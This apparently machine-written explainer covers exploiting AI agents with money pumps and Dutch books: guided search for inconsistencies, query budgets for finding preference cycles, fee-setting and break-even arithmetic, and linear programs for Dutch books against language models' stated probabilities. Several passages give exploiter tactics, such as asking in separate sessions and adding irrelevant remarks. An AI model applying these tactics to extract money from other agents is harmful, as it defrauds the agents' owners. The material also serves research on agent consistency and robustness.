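Fluri and colleagues measured how much a guided search can improve on random testing for finding inconsistencies in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays better than any human. Leela evaluates a position on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). In positions without pawns or castling, rotating the board should not change the evaluation, so a large difference means that at least one of the two evaluations is wrong. As with a cyclic triple, a tester can detect the conflict without knowing which answer is wrong.

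The guided search is an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a collection of candidates by selecting and modifying the best ones. It uses only Leela's evaluations, not its internal workings:

1. Generate 1,000 random positions in which both sides have the same pieces.
2. Evaluate each position before and after a 180-degree rotation. The difference is the position's score.
3. Select high-scoring positions by holding small contests between random members of the collection.
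4. Pair up the selected positions and exchange some pieces between them.
5. Make a small random change to each new position, such as moving or replacing a piece.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to 20 generations, then start again with new random positions until the search has analysed 50,000.

The researchers ran the search three times and compared it with 50,000 random positions.

| Difference in evaluation | Random search | Guided search, three runs |
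|---|---|---|
| above 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9%, 8.8%, 8.5% |
| above 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7%, 3.8%, 3.7% |
| above 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0%, 1.2%, 0.9% |
| above 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.3% |
| above 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09%, 0.2%, 0.08% |

Guided search found small inconsistencies no more often than random search, but it found differences above 0.5 four to ten times as often. It needed 200 to 500 positions on average to find one, compared with about 2,000 for random search. For differences above 0.75, the paper reports that guided search found up to nine times as many, and the second run suggests about 20 times. These ratios are uncertain because 0.01% of 50,000 positions is only about five. Many of the positions guided search found may also be variants of one another, though this matters little to an exploiter who needs only one.

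Fluri and colleagues also tested whether Leela's evaluation stayed the same after its own recommended move. They made the engine stronger by increasing the search behind each evaluation eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 positions. This reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6 and did not eliminate them.

The method could also search for preference cycles. The exploiter would need a score that rises gradually as a triple gets closer to being cyclic. One such score is the lowest of the probabilities that the agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. A triple with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 30% would score 30%, and a triple that scored above 50% would be a cycle. The search could then slightly change a prize or the probability of winning it, and keep the change if the score rose. Small changes of this kind had large effects in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment.

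Fluri and colleagues did not search for preference cycles, so their gains may not carry over. The search would also need many queries up front. Even if the exploiter can read the token probabilities, scoring 1,000 triples takes 6,000 queries, because each triple has three pairs and each pair has two orders. At a base rate of 1%, those triples would already contain about ten cycles. An exploiter who wants any cycle should therefore start with random triples or use a much smaller collection. Guided search is more promising for rarer targets, such as cycles with large margins or high fees.

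The exploiter should search on a copy of the same model version it plans to exploit, because a cycle found in one version may not exist in the next. In the runaway-car task, Chawla and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between the overall rankings of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B, two models from the same family.

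## From a cycle to a reliable money pump: the full query budget

Before a money pump earns anything, the exploiter has to find a cycle, confirm it and choose a fee for each swap. The offers also take queries, since the agent may refuse some of them. Of these steps, finding the cycle often takes the fewest queries.

### Twenty options and a margin of 0.3

Suppose an agent has preferences over 20 options and, in every pair, chooses the option it favours 80% of the time, a choice margin of 0.3. The options form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If 2% of the triples are cyclic, that makes about 23 cyclic triples.

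A first estimate of the budget is about 186 queries. At a base rate of 2%, the exploiter has to test 50 random triples on average to find a cycle, which takes about 117 comparisons. By the repetition formula, confirming the cycle takes 23 repeats of each of its three pairs, or 69 more queries.

This is too low because it leaves out false cycles. After a single round of questions, 16% of this agent's transitive triples look cyclic, while a cyclic triple shows its true cycle only 51% of the time. So only about one in 16 apparent cycles is real, and running the full 69 queries on each of 16 apparent cycles would take 1,104 queries.

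The exploiter can do better by comparing all 190 pairs once, which yields about 12 real cycles and about 180 false ones. It then picks apparent cycles at random and checks their pairs with a sequential test, dropping a triple as soon as one pair contradicts the suspected cycle. If the test stops once one answer leads by five, it is wrong about one time in 1,000 and takes 8.3 queries per pair on average. Most false cycles fail by the second pair. Checking about 16 apparent cycles takes about 260 queries, so finding and confirming a real cycle takes about 450, including the first 190 comparisons.

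### Why fees are expensive to measure

Bisection is the natural way to find the most the agent will pay for each swap. The exploiter offers the swap at a fee in the middle of the plausible range. If the agent accepts, its limit lies in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same offer, four offers narrow a range of $0 to $4 down to 25 cents. Three swaps take 12 queries, far fewer than the search for the cycle.

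With a noisy agent, the exploiter must repeat each offer, and the number of repeats depends on the fee. The limit is the fee at which the agent accepts half the time. The table assumes that the odds of acceptance fall by the same factor for each extra cent, so that acceptance drops from 80% with no fee to 50% at the limit. It shows how many repeats it takes to establish that a fee is below the limit, with an error probability of at most 1 in 60. The last column assumes a sequential test designed for the correct margin.

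| Fee as a share of the limit | Acceptance | Fixed repeats | Sequential test, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | 80% | 23 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 74 | 17 |
| 3/4 | 59% | 279 | 68 |
| 7/8 | 54% | 1,097 | 269 |
| 15/16 | 52% | 4,369 | 1,075 |

Halving the distance between the fee and the limit also halves the margin, which roughly quadruples the number of repeats needed. Bisection moves the fee toward the limit, where the most repeats are needed. If the limit is $2.70 and the starting range is $0 to $4, the first offer, at $2, takes about 260 fixed repeats. The second, at $3, takes about 1,390, and the third, at $2.50, about 3,110. After these three offers, the exploiter knows only that the limit is between $2.50 and $3, and the next offer, at $2.75, would take about 49,700 repeats.

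Even if the exploiter stops after three offers, it needs about 4,760 queries for one swap and 14,300 for three swaps with the same limit. That is over 30 times as many as it needs to find and confirm the cycle. Sequential tests would reduce the number to about a quarter. Since the exploiter doesn't know the margin at each new fee, it should also cap the number of repeats.

### Choosing a fee without finding the limit

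The exploiter doesn't need to know the limit. Its goal is to maximize average income per offer, which is the fee multiplied by the probability of acceptance. For the agent in the table, a fee of half the limit earns 33% of the limit per offer, and a fee at the limit earns 50%. The best fee is about 1.24 times the limit, which earns 52% because the noisy agent still accepts 42% of such offers. A fee of 1.5 times the limit still earns 50%, so a rough guess between 1 and 1.5 times the limit earns nearly as much as the best fee.

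A more decisive agent leaves less room for error in setting the fee. If it accepts 99% of offers when there is no fee and, as the fee rises, the odds fall in the same way, the best fee is about 79% of the limit. These figures depend on the assumed pattern of noise, but in either case the exploiter can compare a few widely spaced fees and keep the one that earns most. If it does this with real offers, the fees from accepted offers help pay for the experiment.

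Once a triple has passed a first check, the exploiter can also add a modest fee to the confirmation questions, asking whether the agent would give up B and $1.35 for A instead of whether it prefers A to B. If the limit is $2.70, this takes about 17 questions per swap with a sequential test. Passing all three tests shows that the cycle persists when each swap carries a fee, which comparisons without fees cannot show.

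### The break-even condition

Let *Q* be the number of queries before trading starts, *c* the cost of one query or offer, *f* the fee per swap, *p* the probability that the agent accepts an offer, and *L* the number of laps. The exploiter makes 1/*p* offers on average for each accepted swap, so a lap of three swaps brings in 3*f* and costs 3*c*/*p*. The pump makes a profit when

3*L*(*f* − *c*/*p*) > *cQ*.

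This is possible only if *fp* is greater than *c*. Otherwise the average offer costs more than it earns, and extra laps only add to the loss.

In the example, suppose each query costs 10 cents and the fee is $1.35, which the agent accepts two times in three.

| Stage | Queries |
|---|---|
| Compare all 190 pairs once | 190 |
| Check about 16 apparent cycles | about 260 |
| Test the $1.35 fee on three swaps | about 50 |
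| Total before trading | about 500 |
| Each lap | 4.5 on average |

The preparation costs $50 and each lap earns $3.60 after the cost of the offers, so the exploiter breaks even on the 14th lap. By then the agent has paid about $57 in fees, and an agent with less cash than that cannot cover the exploiter's costs. At one cent per query, two laps are enough to break even.

An exploiter who first uses 14,300 queries on bisection can charge $2.50 per swap and earn $6.93 per lap. This exploiter does not break even until lap 213, and does not overtake the exploiter who charges $1.35 until about lap 430.

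The simplest objection to money pumps in practice is that discovery may cost more than the pump earns. If the agent in the example stops trading after three laps, the exploiter has earned $10.80 after spending $50 on discovery, a net loss of $39.20. But if several copies of the agent share preferences, the exploiter pays for discovery only once. Five copies that each complete three laps bring in $54, enough to cover that expense.

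### The money pump index

An exploiter with purchase records needs no queries. Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced the money pump index in 2011 to measure how much such records are worth. For a given cycle of purchases, the index is the money a trader could extract divided by what the consumer spent in that cycle.

*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example with three purchases. Put in dollars, the consumer spends $11 on the first bundle when the second would have cost $8, and later spends $9 on the second when the first would have cost $7. The trader could extract $3 and then $2, for a total of $5 out of the $20 spent, so the index is 25%. The third purchase creates two more cycles, with indices of 12.5% and 20%. The average over all three cycles is about 19%.

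This average becomes very hard to compute as records get longer. Kader reports that Smeulders and colleagues proved in 2013 that finding the exact mean or median over all cycles is NP-hard. They also adapted a standard graph algorithm to find the highest and lowest index without listing every cycle. A trader looking to exploit a cycle needs only the highest index, so the huge number of potential cycles in supermarket records is less of an obstacle for the trader than for a researcher who wants the average.

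Kader's new method estimates the average by sampling:

1. Put the observations in a random order.
2. Turn every consecutive stretch of this order into a loop by returning from its last observation to its first. Add a loop for every pair that isn't already included. With 26 observations, this gives 625 loops.
3. Calculate the index of each loop that violates consistent preferences. Give less weight to loops of lengths that turn up more often in random orders.
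4. Repeat with new random orders and take the weighted average.

Kader applied this to the 396 households with inconsistent purchases in the supermarket data of Echenique and colleagues. It took about 1,230 random orders per household on average, or fewer than 800,000 loops. The mean index was 6.07%, almost identical to the 6.10% from counting only cycles of up to four purchases, so the original shortcut lost very little, at least in these data. If a consumer's only violations were in very long cycles, random orders would rarely contain one, and the estimate would need far more samples.

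The best cycle in each household had an index of 9.4% on average, or about $20 at the average monthly food bill of $213. This limits what an exploiter could afford to spend on finding the cycle. The index can also jump when a consumer's purchases change only slightly, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*.

### Finding the best bets against stated probabilities

An agent can also lose money because its beliefs are inconsistent. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes the agent lose whatever happens. Suppose an agent thinks two rival candidates each have a 60% chance of winning, though only one can win. For each candidate, an exploiter can sell the agent a 60-cent bet that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The exploiter collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

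To find the best Dutch book, the exploiter asks for the probability of each event on a list and treats the answers as prices. Let *p*ᵢ be the stated probability of event *i*, and let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The exploiter chooses a stake *b*ᵢ for each event, with negative stakes for bets against it. Its profit in outcome *j* is

Σ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ).

The exploiter wants the stakes that maximize the lowest of these profits, subject to Σ|*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

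In an example from *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), a language model put the chance of a moderate loss on a stock the next day at 40%, the chance of a moderate gain at 38.33%, and the chance of either at 81.67%, though the first two add up to only 78.33%. The best Dutch book is to buy a third of a unit of each of the first two bets and sell a third of a unit of the combined bet. The profit is a third of the 3.34-point gap, or 1.11 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock does.

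The same number also measures how far the probabilities are from being consistent. They would be consistent if the model raised each of the first two by 1.11 points and lowered the third by the same amount. In general, the guaranteed profit equals the smallest *d* such that moving every stated probability by at most *d* can make the list consistent.

### Why no search over triples is needed

With preferences over 14 options, the exploiter may have to search up to 364 triples for a cycle. With beliefs about 14 events, the exploiter asks 14 questions to get a probability for each event, and the linear program then covers every combination of bets at once, however many events the best one involves. The exploiter doesn't have to measure a separate fee, because the stated probabilities are the prices of the bets.

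Andrews explains the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that no Dutch book exists exactly when some consistent set of probabilities fits all the answers. A profit of zero therefore means that the answers so far are consistent. The exploiter can then stop, although a further question could still reveal an inconsistency.

This convenience requires extra computation because the program has to account for every possible combination of outcomes, and 20 unrelated yes-or-no events have more than a million. The exploiter also has to know how the events are logically related. It knows this when it builds the list itself, for example by dividing a stock's return into ranges.

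### How much language models would lose

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 language models for the probabilities of 14 events about a stock's next-day return, using 100 combinations of stock and date and a separate session for each question. The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Forecast accuracy varied much less, though the more consistent models also tended to be more accurate.

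At 10 cents per query, the 14 questions cost $1.40. An exploiter would have to stake about $680 against GPT-OSS-120B to earn that back, but only about $7 against Mistral Small 3.2. Nobody traded with the models, though, and an agent may not bet at exactly the probabilities it states. A margin of 0.21 cents per dollar bet in the agent's favor would eliminate the average profit from GPT-OSS-120B.

Little of this inconsistency was random. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repeats of a question 95% of the time, and averaging the repeats reduced the profit only modestly. The wording mattered much more, since irrelevant remarks could increase the profit by an order of magnitude. In one of the strongest, the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of around 70%. Adding questions that linked two stocks or several days also increased the profit. An exploiter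 can therefore gain more from varying the context and adding related events than from repeating the same questions.

Earlier work tested selected logical rules instead of a whole list of events. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used ten rules, including the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. An inconsistency counted as a violation if it was at least as serious as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. In tests based on questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, broke the rule about opposites 58% of the time. It broke the rule that an event can't be more likely than its consequences 27% of the time.

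Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair GPT-4o mini's forecasts by adjusting its answers to fit a chosen rule. This made the model more consistent on that rule but not reliably on others, so an exploiter may still find one kind of Dutch book that works after another has stopped working. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests language model agents with three simple kinds of Dutch book: different descriptions of the same event, events contained in one another, and an event paired with its opposite.

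Beliefs can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, but the forecasts it would make after hearing tonight's news average 50%. The exploiter can profit by betting before and after the news. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that the largest guaranteed gain from such bets is *D*/(1 + *D*) of the agent's wealth, where *D* is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Here *D* is 0.1, so the maximum is about 9%.

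Andrews also reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) observed that language models can have both inconsistent probabilities, which allow Dutch books, and intransitive preferences, which allow money pumps.

### Agents that look ahead

So far the agent has judged each offer by itself. An agent that knows the full series of offers can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with A. The exploiter plans to offer C for A, then B for C, and finally A for B plus a fee. The agent predicts that it would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave it with A and less money. It prefers C to that, so it takes C and refuses to trade further, and the exploiter never collects the fee.

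*Money Pump with Foresight*, by Rabinowicz, showed that a persistent exploiter can pump an agent with cyclic preferences even if the agent has foresight. Many philosophers had thought that foresight protected such agents. Gustafsson describes a version in which the exploiter repeats offers that the agent refuses, up to a total of three offers. Its weakness is that the agent must trust its own future rationality even after making an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, by Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, presents a pump that doesn't require this trust.

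In Gustafsson's upfront money pump, the agent again starts with A, and the exploiter announces three offers in advance:

1. Pay a small fee to keep A, and the offers end.
2. If the agent refuses, it can swap A for B, and the offers end.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap A for C.

The agent knows that it would accept C at the last step, so the second step is a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. The first step is then a choice between B and A minus the fee. If the fee is small enough, the agent prefers A minus the fee, so it pays to keep something it already had.

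This pump also reduces the exploiter's query budget, because the exploiter only needs to measure the fee between A and B. But each run produces just one payment. A longer version can extract more than $1,000,000, provided that adding small, equal sums of money to the options doesn't change the agent's preferences. Both versions require an agent that predicts its own choices correctly. An agent that picks its favoured option only 80% of the time may go wrong at any step, and the exploiter could end up swapping B for A without collecting a fee.

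### Agents that remember or stick to a plan

An agent may notice after one lap that it has the option it started with but less money. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes this objection. Philosophers discuss a related idea, resolute choice, in which the agent decides at the start to refuse every offer and keeps to that plan.

Gustafsson replies to several versions of this idea. If the agent keeps to the plan although it now prefers to trade, it acts against its own preferences, which he considers irrational. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it escapes the pump only by giving up the cycle, which supports the claim that the cycle was flawed. If it refuses the last swap just because it could once have kept A for free, it lets a lost opportunity influence its choice, as people do when they count sunk costs.

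These replies defend the argument that cyclic preferences are irrational. They don't help the exploiter, who earns nothing from an agent that refuses to trade, whether or not the refusal is rational. Gustafsson says explicitly that the argument does not depend on such pumps being likely. Memory affects profit mainly by limiting the number of laps. An AI agent that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones may repeat the same lap indefinitely.

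### Preferences worth less than a cent

Money has a smallest unit, so an agent might be willing to pay 0.4 cents to swap B for A but refuse to pay a whole cent. Gustafsson suggests charging the fee only with some probability. For example, the exploiter could offer the swap with a one-in-five chance that the agent must pay one cent, which costs the agent 0.2 cents on average and still leaves the exploiter with no risk in the trade.

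This preserves the philosophical argument but seldom makes the pump profitable. If the agent accepts two such offers in three, each offer earns 0.13 cents on average. To profit, the exploiter needs queries that cost less than that, even before counting the cost of the search.

### What the exploiter is allowed to know

An agent can lose money to someone better informed without being irrational. *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz 2014) therefore considers only exploiters who know no more than the agent does. Gustafsson similarly requires the agent to know the whole series of offers in advance.

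An exploiter who has asked 500 questions may know more about the agent's preferences than the agent has worked out. The agent could find the same cycle by asking itself the same questions, but it can't find out which offers are coming unless the exploiter discloses them. The exploiter can profit from undisclosed offers, but that profit is weak evidence that the agent is irrational. If the exploiter discloses the offers, an agent with foresight could stop the simple pump, so the exploiter has to use one like the upfront pump instead.

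Rabinowicz adds that even an agent with cyclic preferences can avoid exploitation if it decides on all the offers together instead of one by one. It can then see that accepting them all would leave it with what it started with and less money. Deciding on them together is relatively easy when the offers arrive at the same time, but much harder when they are spread out, because the agent has to commit in advance to its later choices.

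Andrews and Sarkar's experiments fit this view. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in a single query, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. An exploiter would therefore do better to ask about each event in a separate session, and to offer the bets separately too.
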